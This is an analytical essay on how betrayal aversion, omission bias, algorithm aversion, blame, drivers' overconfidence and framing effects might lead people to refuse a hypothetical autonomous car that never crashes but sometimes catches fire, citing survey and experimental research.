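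Averages may hide the difference between people who mind betrayal and people who don't. Aimone and colleagues had 56 economics students play both versions of the game, one with a person and one with a lottery, and state the lowest chance of a fair split that they would accept. On average they asked for 53.5 per cent from a person and 49.4 per cent from a lottery. But only 44.6 per cent of the students demanded better odds from a person, while 23.2 per cent treated the two alike and 32.1 per cent demanded better odds from the lottery. If attitudes to products vary as much, some people would find the fire car's betrayal intolerable and others wouldn't see it as a betrayal.

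In March 2021 an experiment with 888 Americans tested how people react to betrayal by a vaccine. More than a third were averse to it, and willingness to be vaccinated fell by 8 to 26 per cent, with the largest falls when the risk came from scientists or the government. This supports Koehler and Gershoff's finding, though a smaller share of people showed the aversion than in the airbag study. It also suggests that people would refuse the fire car more often if they could identify someone responsible for the fire. The thought experiment stipulates that the fire is pure chance, so it should provoke less of this reaction than a real car fire, which would involve a manufacturer and probably a faulty part.

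### Vaccines and the choice to do nothing

Koehler and Gershoff's results resemble an older finding about vaccines. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron described a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some of the children who received it. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate, per 10,000 children, at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Anyone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10, yet most people answered well below 9. Among these reluctant participants, the average answer was about 5.

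Ritov and Baron saw this as omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. A parent might see killing a child by vaccinating as worse than letting the child die of the flu. Participants were more reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that the vaccine was dangerous only to a certain group of children, even though no test could identify those children and the overall risk was the same. Drivers might likewise be more reluctant to ride in the fire car if they suspected that the fires came from a few cars with bad batteries, although their own odds would be no worse.

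In 2003 Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb questioned whether omission bias is so general. They argued that the evidence from vaccination studies was weak, partly because of how the questionnaires collected answers, and their own experiments found no general preference for inaction. Baron and Ritov replied in 2004 with new data in which the bias persisted. They also found a small bias towards whatever is normal, but it could not account for the omission bias. In 2022 Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman combined the results from 21 samples and found that people do tend to judge harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions. The effect was moderate on average but varied widely between studies. So the bias seems to be real in moral judgement but less consistent when people decide about their own family's risks.

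Even a strong bias toward inaction would explain little about the choice to ride. A parent can refuse a vaccine by doing nothing, but someone who refuses the fire car and still wants to travel has to drive another car, so both choices are actions. Driving can also kill bystanders, which the fire car never does, so a person worried about causing harm by acting has a reason to prefer the fire car. Berman and Kupor (2020) found that people become much more willing to accept a larger harm for a larger benefit when every option involves committing some harm. Reminding drivers that they endanger pedestrians might therefore make them less resistant to the fire car.

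The average reluctant parent in Ritov and Baron's study wanted the vaccine to be about twice as safe as the disease, and the fire car is far more than twice as safe as driving. However, the average doesn't show how many parents would have accepted a vaccine death rate of one in 10,000, and some people may reject any vaccine that can kill.

Omission bias is more relevant when one option is to do nothing. Someone who already owns a car can keep it, but has to act to replace it with the fire car. If a regulator approves the fire car, later deaths can be traced to that decision, whereas the crash deaths that follow a refusal seem normal. Similarly, putting a child in the fire car feels to a parent like exposing the child to a new danger, while driving to school in the old car feels routine.

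### Forgiving a person and not a machine

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human decision-maker to an algorithm that performs better, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in a 2015 paper. In some of their experiments, participants could earn money by accurately predicting how well business school applicants would do on the course. They chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, which in some versions were their own. Before choosing, some watched the model make forecasts, some watched the human, and others watched both or neither.

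The model was more accurate than the human, but it still made mistakes. People who had seen it perform were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had watched it beat the human. Watching the human make larger mistakes did not put them off the human in the same way. Participants seem to have expected the model to be nearly perfect and to have given up on it when it made mistakes.

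It isn't clear that the fire car would provoke the same reaction. Its driving algorithm never makes a mistake, and its battery fires don't result from bad decisions. But passengers might not separate the software from the rest of the car, and every fire would be a conspicuous failure of the machine. People who rejected the car after the first fires would have less reason to do so than Dietvorst's participants, who could learn something about how good a forecaster was from its errors. Everyone would already know the car's death rate, so they would learn nothing new about its safety from a fire.

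In a later paper (2018), Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people chose an imperfect algorithm much more often if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Passengers can't adjust the chance of a fire. A car that let them choose the route or speed might still attract more riders, although neither choice would make them safer.

Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti proposed another explanation in 2020. They argued that people facing an uncertain task favour whichever method has the best chance of an almost perfect answer, even if it is worse on average. Human judgement sometimes seems to offer that chance because it is erratic. On a car journey, a perfect result is arriving alive, which the fire car achieves more often than a human driver. By this explanation, people should accept the car unless they believe their own driving is perfect.

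Algorithm aversion also depends on the task. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people making visual estimates and predicting the popularity of songs gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when people chose between an algorithm and their own judgement. A 2020 literature review by Johannes Schwienbacher, quoted by Rachlinski and Wistrich, lists driving among the tasks where people tend to be averse to algorithms, along with medicine and moral decisions in law and war. The forecasting studies alone therefore don't show that people distrust machines in general. The evidence about driving comes mostly from experiments on blame.

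### Blame for the same crash

In these experiments, researchers describe a crash to two groups and change only whether a human or the car was driving. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* reports that people blamed the autonomous car more, and trusted it less, in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, the result was sharply reversed. Qiyuan Zhang and colleagues had published the same five-to-one pattern in 2021. According to Rachlinski and Wistrich, the driver in the exceptional scenario had a chance to anticipate the danger, and participants may have thought a human could do this better. Nobody can anticipate the fire in the thought experiment, so this reason for blaming a human more would not apply.

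Rachlinski and Wistrich review many similar studies. In a study by Peng Liu, Yong Du and Zhigang Xu (2019), people felt worse about crashes involving self-driving cars than about those involving human drivers, and rated them as more serious, even when the victim died in both. They also assigned the self-driving car more responsibility when somebody else had caused the crash. Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley put people in a driving simulator where another car hit them. Those who had been driving blamed the other car, which was at fault, but those who had been using an autonomous system blamed the system.

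People do not always blame the machine more than the human. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described cases in which a car under shared human and machine control killed a pedestrian. When only one made an error, people blamed whichever it was, but when both did, they blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers worried that the public would react too weakly to faulty software, the opposite of the usual concern. Joo-Wha Hong, Yunwen Wang and Paulina Lanz (2020) gave people a fictional news story in which a human or an autonomous car either got a sick man to hospital or caused a fatal crash. Readers praised the autonomous car more for the rescue but blamed the two equally for the death.

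These results can be reconciled. Awad and colleagues compared a human and a machine in the same car, and a person who fails to supervise is easy to blame. Most of the studies that found more blame for machines had no human supervisor in the car. The spontaneously combusting car has none either, so people would probably blame its maker. Yet Charles Naquin and Terri Kurtzberg found in 2004 that organisations were blamed less for accidents caused by technology than for those caused by human behaviour. If people regard a random fire as a technical failure, they might blame the car's maker less than they would blame a company whose engineers had taught a car to drive badly.

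### How judges treat a self-driving taxi

Most of this research used members of the public. Rachlinski and Wistrich instead tested trial judges, who decide such cases for a living. They recruited 967 at judicial education conferences, almost all of them in the United States, and gave each judge a short case about a taxi that had hit a pedestrian. Depending on the version, glare from a mirrored building had fooled either a human driver or a self-driving taxi's sensors. The judges read that the company owned both kinds of taxi and that the two had similar accident rates.

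In one version, given to 531 judges, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone, and the judges had to divide the fault between her and the taxi. On average they assigned the taxi 52 per cent of the fault when it drove itself and 43 per cent when a human drove it. The difference could decide the case, because a pedestrian who bears more than half the fault recovers no damages. When the taxi drove itself, 67 per cent of judges put at least half the fault on it, compared with 51 per cent when a human drove it.

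Rachlinski and Wistrich also varied the driver's name for the judges in Minnesota and Texas, so that it suggested a white man, a white woman or a black man.

| Who was driving | Average share of fault | Judges who assigned the taxi at least half |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous system | 52% | 67% |
| Bonnie | 47% | 60% |
| DeShawn | 43% | 49% |
| Brad | 39% | 43% |

The machine did significantly worse than Brad and DeShawn, but its difference from Bonnie was small enough to be due to chance. Judges treated human drivers differently when only the first name changed, so a gap of nine percentage points does not prove that they are especially hostile to machines.

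The other version went to 436 judges, about a fifth of whom gave no figure. The taxi company had accepted full liability, so the judges only had to set damages for pain and suffering. The injuries were identical, but the average award was $330,000 for the self-driving taxi and $256,000 for the human-driven one. A few very large awards raised both averages, and the median was $100,000 in each case. The clearest difference was in awards of zero, which 21 judges gave when a human was driving and only nine gave when the taxi drove itself. Nearly all of the gap in the averages came from judges who identified as Republicans.

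Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that the judges were biased, but they consider other explanations. Judges might reasonably blame a machine more for an error, since engineers have time to prepare for glare while a driver has only an instant to react. Greater blame can't justify different damages for the same injury, although some judges may have imagined that the self-driving taxi hit harder because it didn't brake. The company's wealth can't explain the gap, because the same company was the defendant either way.

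The bias, if it is one, is too small to justify refusing the fire car. Refusing it makes sense only if its victims are about six times worse off, whereas an average award 29 per cent higher suggests that judges thought the machine's victim only somewhat worse off. Extra blame may raise the price of an autonomous car or discourage companies from making one, but on these figures it doesn't give anyone a good reason to drive themselves instead.

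### Whether a driver would have done better

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on autonomous vehicle safety, thinks such comparisons miss how the public will decide. The industry relies on positive risk balance, the standard that autonomous cars should cause less total harm than comparable human driving. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman accepts this standard as a minimum but predicts that people will consider each serious crash separately and ask whether they would have avoided it themselves. If they think so, he expects them to judge against the company and give it no credit for the crashes its cars prevented.

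Koopman's main example is a crash involving a robotaxi from the company Cruise. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. It then set off again to pull over, dragging her along the street. Koopman lists five mistakes the robotaxi made, including speeding up towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and guesses that readers will find the dragging hardest to forgive. Human drivers might have made several of the other mistakes, but few would have driven on after seeing a woman go under their car.

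Koopman's question has two answers when applied to the fire car. If the question is whether a better driver could have saved the passengers, the answer is always no. The fires have no equivalent of the dragging, where a machine does something that any person would have known not to do. On that reading, fires should damage the fire car's reputation less than crashes damage an ordinary robotaxi's.

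But a bereaved family is more likely to ask whether the victim would have survived by driving their old car that day, and the answer is almost always yes. Fatal crashes are so rare on any one trip that practically everyone who burned would have arrived safely in their old car. Practically everyone who dies in a crash would likewise have arrived safely in the fire car. Only the fires would make this kind of news, though, because people who would otherwise have crashed get home without knowing it. Judging the fire car one death at a time is a faulty test, because the car always looks like the wrong choice, however much safer it is. A person deciding whether to get in doesn't know which trip will end in a fire, so the only useful comparison is between the chances of dying in each car.

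Koopman offers his test as a prediction of public opinion, not a recommendation, and he has no survey to support it. He imagines robotaxis a thousand times safer than human drivers, which would cut 40,000 deaths a year to 40, all horrific and of a kind no human driver would cause. He writes that the benefit might still make those deaths acceptable, but he uses the case to show how vulnerable a statistical argument could be. The fire car would cause about a hundred times as many dreadful deaths as these robotaxis. He also allows that the public might become more forgiving if robotaxis proved to be 10 or 100 times safer than human drivers in fatal crashes, and the fire car barely meets the lower figure.

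Koopman's prediction depends on which driver people have in mind when they ask if a human would have done better. He thinks readers of the news compare the machine with themselves rather than with the average for all drivers, which includes those who are drunk or exhausted. Most readers believe they drive better than average.

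## Drivers who believe they are safer than average

Crash risk varies between drivers, so someone who drives unusually well has a sound reason to turn down an autonomous car that is only a little safer than the average driver. But most people think they are safer than average, a tendency psychologists call illusory superiority, so drivers can be mistaken in counting themselves among the much safer ones. Even a driver who is much safer than others can be in more danger driving than riding in the thought experiment's spontaneously combusting car.

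### How much drivers differ

About 91 per cent of adults in front seats wore a seat belt in 2024, according to NHTSA, but 48 per cent of the occupants who died had not. Dividing each group's share of the deaths by its share of the people on the road gives unbelted occupants nearly ten times the death rate of belted ones:

(48 ÷ 8.8) ÷ (52 ÷ 91.2) ≈ 9.6

The belt doesn't account for all of that, because people who leave it off also take other risks. NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026) shows that 64 per cent of drunk drivers who died in passenger vehicles were unbelted, compared with 41 per cent of drivers who died with no alcohol in their blood.

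Of the 11,904 people who died in crashes involving a drunk driver, 73 per cent were the drunk drivers or their passengers. Drunk driving helps to explain why risk changes with age. Among drivers in fatal crashes, 28 per cent of those aged 21 to 24 were drunk, but only 7 per cent of those aged 75 or over. Old age brings other dangers, and drivers over 80 crash more often than those in their early seventies. Speeding adds to the differences in risk, since 19 per cent of the drivers in fatal crashes were speeding.

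Staying sober and wearing a seat belt take no skill, yet they put a person's risk of dying in a crash well below average. According to NHTSA's figures, about 43 per cent of the passenger-vehicle occupants who died in 2024 were belted and not driving drunk. If drunk drivers cover only one or two per cent of all miles, such people make up about 90 per cent of the traffic, so their risk is roughly half the average (43 ÷ 90). Most drivers could truthfully say they are much less likely to die than the average figure implies.

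### How safe a driver has to be to refuse

In *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon considers a rational buyer offered an autonomous car that is 10 per cent safer than the average driver, so it has nine accidents where average drivers have ten. An average driver would be safer switching, but a driver with half the average risk would face 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 times as much danger in the autonomous car and is right to refuse it.

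The fire car is much harder to beat on safety, because a driver's own risk would have to be less than about a sixth of the average occupant's. The table compares the two cars, again at 12,000 miles a year.

| Present risk, compared with the average occupant | Chance of death each year | In a car 10% safer than average | In the fire car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 in 11,200 | slightly safer | 6 times safer |
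| Half | 1 in 22,400 | 1.8 times riskier | 3 times safer |
| A third | 1 in 33,600 | 2.7 times riskier | 2 times safer |
| A sixth | 1 in 67,200 | 5.4 times riskier | about the same |
| A tenth | 1 in 112,000 | 9 times riskier | 1.6 times riskier |

Skill alone won't get a driver to the bottom of the table, because some of the danger comes from other people. In 2024, 1,858 people died in crashes involving a drunk driver while travelling in a different vehicle. Over 3,294 billion miles, that comes to

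1,858 ÷ 32,940 ≈ 0.056 deaths per 100 million miles

or nearly half of the fire car's entire rate of 0.119. Crashes with large lorries killed 3,753 people in other vehicles, which is another 0.114, though the two groups overlap slightly. Some of those people's own drivers caused the crash or could have avoided it. But suppose that in half of the lorry deaths the other driver could have done nothing. The two dangers together would then almost equal the fire car's rate, before counting sober people in ordinary cars who speed, look at their phones or fall asleep.

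Careful drivers can reduce even this part of the risk. They can leave room for other people's mistakes and stay off the roads at night, when 31 per cent of drivers in fatal crashes are drunk, compared with 10 per cent by day. A traffic-safety chapter from Science Serving Society argues that drivers could bring their crash risk close to that of commercial pilots in the air, and adds that pilots have the third-lowest crash rate on the road among 40 occupations. But careful drivers can't guard against everything. The neurosurgeon Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, describes a driver going about 98 miles an hour in downtown San Francisco who hit a vehicle and set off a seven-car chain reaction that killed a person in another car.

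### What drivers claim about themselves

The best-known evidence of illusory superiority comes from the Swedish researcher Ola Svenson, who in 1981 asked students in Sweden and the United States to compare their driving with that of the others in the study. *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* (Koppel, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) reports that 77 per cent of the Swedish group and 88 per cent of the American group thought they were safer than the median driver. Svenson had only about 80 people in each country, but Koppel and colleagues repeated the study with 1,203 Americans, who compared themselves with drivers in their own state. More than 90 per cent put themselves in the safer half when they answered in percentiles.

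Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, asked an online sample of American drivers how safely they drove and how safe a self-driving car would have to be. Most wanted it to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one, buy one, or allow such cars on public roads. According to the radio programme The Loh Down on Science, the sample was 500 people, who wanted the cars to match the safest 1 per cent of human drivers.

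Driving skill is difficult to accept as a reason for keeping a safer car off public roads. Good drivers have a reason to keep driving, but not to keep worse drivers out of a safer car, particularly when they have to share the road with them. People do seem to recognise this when the question is who should use the car rather than whether it should be allowed. *We Think We're Better Drivers Than Autonomous Vehicles*, by Gaskell, summarises a Harvard study in which about 77 per cent of participants rated themselves above automated vehicles, and people preferred more automation for others than for themselves. Confidence in their own driving could therefore explain why someone would recommend the fire car to a neighbour but refuse to ride in it.

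Thinking badly of other drivers doesn't make people much keener on AI drivers. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI*, analysed a national American survey in which 49 per cent said people in their area drove less safely than five years earlier. Among people with the same general attitude to AI, those who were more worried about local driving rated AI slightly better against human drivers. But the more worried people were also warier of AI in general, and the two effects almost cancelled out.

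*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) is the most detailed study of how drivers' ratings of their own safety relate to the safety they demand. In the first of its three parts, 1,745 people from a nationally representative American panel estimated what percentage of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. The median answer was 66 per cent. They also said what percentage of an average driver's accidents an Uber or Lyft ride would have to avoid for them to accept it. Half were asked about a self-driving car, and the rest about a human driver whose safety record the company had made available. Only 11 per cent would accept an autonomous car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver. People who rated themselves as safer drivers demanded a higher level of safety.

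The slider had no setting for a driver who was worse than average, which may have inflated the self-ratings. In the second part, 896 people therefore ranked themselves against all American drivers, from 0 for the least safe to 100 for the safest, and answered the question about the ride on the same scale. The median self-ranking was 76. People again demanded more safety from an autonomous car than from a human driver. However, 19 people said they would ride in an autonomous car that drove as badly as the worst drivers in the country, while only one would accept a human driver that bad.

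The fire car should meet almost any safety requirement that people could choose on either scale. It avoids every crash, which was the highest requirement on the first scale, and few if any human drivers could match its death rate. The exception is the top answer on the second scale, "Only if it were 100% safe". The fire car can't meet that requirement because it sometimes burns its passengers, though no car that people drive themselves could meet it either.

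### Whether most drivers could be right

"Average" can mean the median or the mean. Only half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver, but nearly all can have fewer crashes than the mean (the total number of crashes divided by the number of drivers) if a few drivers have most of the crashes.

The Norwegian road-safety researcher Rune Elvik tested this against crash records. In Elvik (2013), in *Er det mulig at flertallet av førere er sikrere enn gjennomsnittsføreren?*, one set of records covers 29,531 drivers in Connecticut, 89 per cent of whom had no crash between 1931 and 1933. A clean record is partly luck, so Elvik estimated each driver's long-term risk with a formula that pulls the record towards the mean:

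expected crashes = x + (mean ÷ variance) × (mean − x)

Here x is the driver's number of crashes. The mean was 0.126 and the variance 0.145, so a driver with no crashes should expect 0.110 crashes over another three years, 13 per cent below the mean. Drivers with no crashes in the first period actually averaged 0.101 in the following three years, 11 per cent below that period's mean.

Across eleven sets of records, between 60 and 90 per cent of drivers were safer than the mean, so people who say they are may well be right. But in most of the sets, this majority was only 10 to 20 per cent safer than the mean, far less than the 66 per cent that the median respondent claimed. The formula gives everyone with the same record the same estimate, so it can't identify exceptionally safe drivers. It also counts crashes of every kind, and death rates vary more between drivers, as the figures on drink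 and seat belts suggest. Elvik adds that none of the studies of self-rated safety had checked the respondents' own crash records.

His objection doesn't apply to people who rank themselves against the median, as Svenson's students did, but they have a different defence. In *Apparent Overconfidence*, Benoît and Dubra (2011) argue that rational people could give such answers because nobody knows exactly how well they drive. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2009) illustrate this in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* with three equally common kinds of driver, whose chances of causing an accident in a given period are 80 per cent, 40 per cent and zero. At first, nobody knows which kind they are. After one period, 60 per cent have caused no accident. Each of them should now put their chance of belonging to the safest third at five in nine, and their chance of causing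 an accident in the next period at 22 per cent, against an average of 40. So 60 per cent of drivers rationally consider themselves better than average.

There is a limit to how far this can go. If a fraction y of drivers each believe, with a probability of at least q, that they are in the safest fraction x, their beliefs can all be rational only if

q × y ≤ x

Among Svenson's American students, 82.5 per cent put themselves in the safest 30 per cent. If each meant that they were at least as likely as not to belong there, q is 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.825 = 0.41, well over the limit of 0.30. In Shariff and colleagues' second survey, half the respondents put themselves in the safest 24 per cent, which gives 0.25 against a limit of 0.24. Shariff's sample, the better of the two, therefore barely shows overconfidence by this test. Even Svenson's result could be rational if the students were averaging the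 positions they might hold, rather than reporting where they were at least as likely as not to be.

This doesn't prove that drivers judge themselves well. When Benoît and colleagues gave 129 people a quiz of logic and maths puzzles and let them bet on their own ranking, they found no overconfidence, but later experiments of this kind did find some. People may also mean different things by good driving. The Association for Psychological Science's *When It Comes To Driving, Most People Think Their Skills are Above Average* describes experiments in which participants considered themselves exceptional by their own definition of a good driver. The gap between how they rated themselves and others disappeared only when the researchers told them to use an expert definition. A driver who values quick reactions and one who values patience can each think they are the better driver, but these opinions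 are a poor guide to which of them is more likely to die in a crash.

### Taking skill out of the comparison

This dispute hardly affects the case for the fire car. If the median respondent really did have 66 per cent fewer accidents than average, and their risk of death fell in proportion, they would have about a third of the average risk, and the fire car would still be twice as safe. The fire car's true advantage would be larger, because the survey asked what would happen if everyone drove like the respondent, who actually shares the road with other drivers. To have a good reason to refuse, a driver would have to be about 84 per cent less likely to die than the average occupant, with other people's mistakes included. A few people might claim to be that safe. According to Bonnefon, 5 per cent of those who ranked themselves gave a score of 100, reserved for the best driver in the United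 States.

Overconfidence could still cause refusals if people never do the calculation and treat their own risk at the wheel as zero. To test this, researchers could tell each participant their baseline risk, based on their age, mileage, driving record and local traffic, and then offer them a fire car with a lower risk. Driving skill can't affect the fire, so overconfidence about it can influence the choice only by lowering the participant's estimate of their present risk. Once that estimate is fixed, overconfidence can't explain a refusal.

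Participants would have to believe the figure. Someone told that their risk is one in 22,400 might assume this applies to other people with the same record but not to them, so the researchers should also ask each participant what they think their own risk is. A simpler version could recruit people who never drive. If someone who travels everywhere in a friend's car refuses the fire car, confidence in their own driving can't be the reason, though they may overrate the friend's.

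No published study appears to have run this test. Shariff and colleagues came closest in their second survey. They told respondents that an average driver has a one in 600 lifetime chance of dying in a crash, and that always riding in a car 50 per cent safer would cut it to one in 1,200. But respondents could still assume that their own risk was lower than average. The autonomous car in the question could also crash, so they may have imagined accidents that they would have avoided if they had been driving.

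The third part of the study offers indirect evidence. Of 1,925 people recruited on MTurk, half read an explanation of illusory superiority that used driving as one of its examples. They ranked themselves at about 61 on average, compared with 73 among those who hadn't read it. They also required less safety from a human driver. But they required about as much from an autonomous car as the others did, with a difference small enough to be chance. If people demanded so much of autonomous cars because they thought highly of their own driving, lowering that opinion should have made them less demanding.

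The regressions in the journal version, Shariff (2021), show the same pattern. In the second survey, people who ranked themselves at 90 or above had about a seventh of other people's odds of accepting a human driver at the 90 level. For an autonomous car at the same level, their odds were a little over half of other people's. Some of this link between self-ranking and demands may not be about driving, since people gave both answers on the same 100-point scale and may have tended to pick similar numbers. Either way, self-ranking was less strongly linked to accepting an autonomous car than to accepting a human driver.

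Slotkin argues that illusory superiority is slowing the adoption of cars that would save lives. He thinks people compare a new technology with an idealised version of themselves. That fits the surveys in which people who rated their own driving highly demanded more of autonomous cars, but the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. The only experiment here that lowered people's opinion of their driving didn't change their demands on autonomous cars, which counts against his argument.

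An incident in Slotkin's essay suggests a different reason for reluctance. In January 2026 he was riding in a Waymo robotaxi when it stopped behind a construction dumpster and stayed there after the light turned green. A month earlier he had argued in *The New York Times* that resistance to these cars was an ethical failure. Now he wondered whether he had been too certain, and he couldn't easily shake the feeling that the car was broken. He doesn't mention thinking that he would have driven better. He wants the federal government to make every operator report its crash rates per mile and by location, but he accepts that data won't end people's fears. Thomas Lee, a doctor he interviewed who studies how patients experience their care, thinks the companies should also measure how safe people feel and publish the results. Slotkin notes that people who have ridden in autonomous cars trust them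 far more than people who haven't. Some of that difference must exist because people who already trust the cars are more willing to try one. But if riding does build trust, it could persuade people who judge their own driving accurately.

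## How the question changes the answer

The fire car is hypothetical, so the only way to find out how many people would refuse it is to ask them, and their answers would depend partly on the wording. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by describing the same facts in different words or numbers. Psychologists have found several that are relevant here.

### Four questions about one car

Suppose four surveys open with the same paragraph. It explains that the car never crashes, that it occasionally catches fire and kills everyone inside, and that human-driven traffic kills about 39,000 Americans a year, or one for every 7,000 cars. Each survey then adds one sentence and asks whether people would ride in the car:

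- If everyone used this car, it would kill about 3,900 people a year.
- If everyone used this car, it would prevent about 35,000 deaths a year.
- The yearly risk of death in this car is one in 70,000.
- This car is 90 per cent safer than human-driven traffic.

Each of the four sentences can be calculated from the others, so a consistent person would give the same answer to all four. No published experiment appears to have compared these questions, but researchers have tested each kind of wording on other topics. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans roughly 500 questions over four sessions, including repeats of experiments that the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West published in 2008. They ran these experiments again in the last session, a few weeks later, and the results hardly changed.

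### Deaths caused and deaths prevented

The classic test of gain and loss wording is a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. A disease will kill 600 people unless the country adopts one of two programmes. In one version, programme A saves 200 people, while programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the other version, 400 people die under A, while B has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that everyone does. Both versions describe the same outcomes. When Toubia and colleagues used the problem with a scale from 1 (strongly favour A) to 6 (strongly favour B), the average answer was 2.85 for the version about people saved and 3.84 for the version about deaths. The preference moved from the certain outcome to the gamble.

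That result doesn't apply directly to the fire car, since neither car offers a certain outcome. A closer comparison is a 1982 study in which Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, students and doctors to imagine that they had lung cancer. Of 100 people who had surgery, 90 would survive the operation and 34 would be alive after five years. Of 100 who had radiation, all would survive the treatment but only 22 would be alive after five years. Radiation was the choice of 18 per cent of people who were told how many patients would survive, and 44 per cent of those who were told how many would die.

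Like the fire car, surgery kills some people itself but gives the rest a better chance, and more people turned it down when they read how many it killed. Choosing radiation could still be sensible because surgery left fewer people alive after one year, a drawback the fire car doesn't have. This evidence suggests that more people would refuse the car when the survey describes 3,900 deaths than when it describes 35,000 deaths prevented.

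Some of those extra refusals might not be mistakes. David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and the framing effect in the disease problem disappeared when he specified exact numbers. People might similarly take 3,900 deaths as a minimum, especially for a new technology. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that a speaker's choice of words is also a clue. Someone who mentions the deaths a car causes rather than the deaths it prevents probably finds those deaths worrying. A survey could guard against both problems by giving exact figures for deaths caused and deaths prevented in every version and changing only which comes first.

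### One in 70,000

People judging a ratio often pay too much attention to the number of cases and too little to the total. Toubia and colleagues asked participants to choose between two trays of marbles, where drawing a black marble would win $2. The small tray held one black marble among ten, and the large tray held eight among a hundred. The small tray gave the better chance, but 36 per cent of participants chose the large one. In 1997, Kimihiko Yamagishi found the same error in judgments about deaths. People rated a disease that kills 1,286 people in 10,000 as riskier than one that kills 24.14 in 100, although the second is almost twice as deadly.

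The wording of a risk also affects experts' decisions. In 2000 Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When told that similar patients had a 20 per cent chance of committing violence, 21 per cent of the clinicians refused to discharge him. When told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit violence, 41 per cent refused, perhaps because it is easier to picture twenty violent people than a percentage.

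By that reasoning, "14 cars in every million" should sound worse than "one car in 70,000", though the rates are the same. But Stefania Pighin and colleagues found in 2011 that people judged a chance of 1 in 200 to be larger than a chance of 5 in 1,000, which suggests the opposite. Miroslav Sirota and colleagues pooled such experiments in 2014 and found that the effect was real but small. It is hard to predict which wording of the fire car's risk would put more people off.

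The period matters more. The same two cars can look quite different over a trip and over a lifetime:

| Period | Human-driven car | Fire car |
|---|---|---|
| One ten-mile trip | 1 in 8.4 million | 1 in 84 million |
| One year | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 70,000 |
| Fifty years | 1 in 140 | 1 in 1,400 |

In 1978, Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether the way a crash risk is presented changes attitudes to seat belts. Some people read that the chance of dying in a crash was about one in 3.5 million on each trip, and others that it was about one in 100 over fifty years of driving. Of those who read the single-trip figure, 10 per cent expected to wear a seat belt more often, compared with 39 per cent of those who read the lifetime figure. Support for compulsory protection was 54 per cent in the single-trip group and 78 per cent in the lifetime group.

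Stating the risks over a lifetime would probably make people more willing to accept the fire car. Drivers can easily dismiss a one in 8.4 million risk, but one in 140 is harder to ignore. The fire risk grows in the same proportion, but people who picture themselves burning already take it seriously.

### Ninety per cent safer

In one of the experiments that Toubia and colleagues repeated, people read about a built-in car fire extinguisher that would cost $300 per car. One group read that it would save 150 people who would otherwise die each year in a certain type of car fire. Another group read that it would save 98 per cent of those 150 people, and another that it would save 95 per cent of them. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they would support making the extinguisher compulsory.

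| People saved | Average support | Average when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4.03 | 3.97 |
| 98 per cent of 150 | 4.29 | 4.22 |
| 95 per cent of 150 | 4.30 | 4.27 |

People supported the extinguisher more when it saved fewer lives. Support for a $500 seat belt followed the same pattern, averaging 4.44 when the belt would save 500 drivers a year and 4.75 when it would save 98 per cent of those 500. Slovic and colleagues had found a stronger effect in 2002 with airport safety equipment. On a scale from 0 to 20, average support was 10.4 for saving 150 lives, 13.6 for saving 98 per cent of 150, and 10.9 for saving 85 per cent.

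The usual explanation is that few people know whether 150 lives is a lot, whereas 98 per cent is obviously close to the best possible result. Survey respondents should therefore support the fire car more when told it is 90 per cent safer than when told how many deaths it prevents. The gain might be modest, though, since in the extinguisher experiment it was about a quarter of a point, and average support was high in every group.

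Percentages can mislead people when researchers ask how much safety they require. A car that is 99 per cent safer sounds only a little better than one that is 90 per cent safer, but it would kill about 390 people a year instead of 3,900. "Safer" is also ambiguous, because the reduction in risk for someone inside the car is only about 84 per cent.

Another way to describe the fire car is to start with the danger it removes completely, which is crashing. In a 1982 study, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked people about a vaccine that would halve the risk from a disease expected to affect 20 per cent of the population. When the vaccine was said to protect half the people who took it, 40 per cent of participants wanted it. When it was said to give complete protection against one of two equally common strains, 57 per cent did.

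The vaccine finding suggests people should like a car that eliminates crashes and leaves only fires. The airbag experiments suggest the opposite, since most people rejected the safer product once it could itself kill them. This may be because the vaccine doesn't cause the remaining strain, whereas the car causes the remaining deaths. Opening the description with "it never crashes" might persuade some people, but the description would still have to mention the fires.

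### Giving up an old risk and accepting a new one

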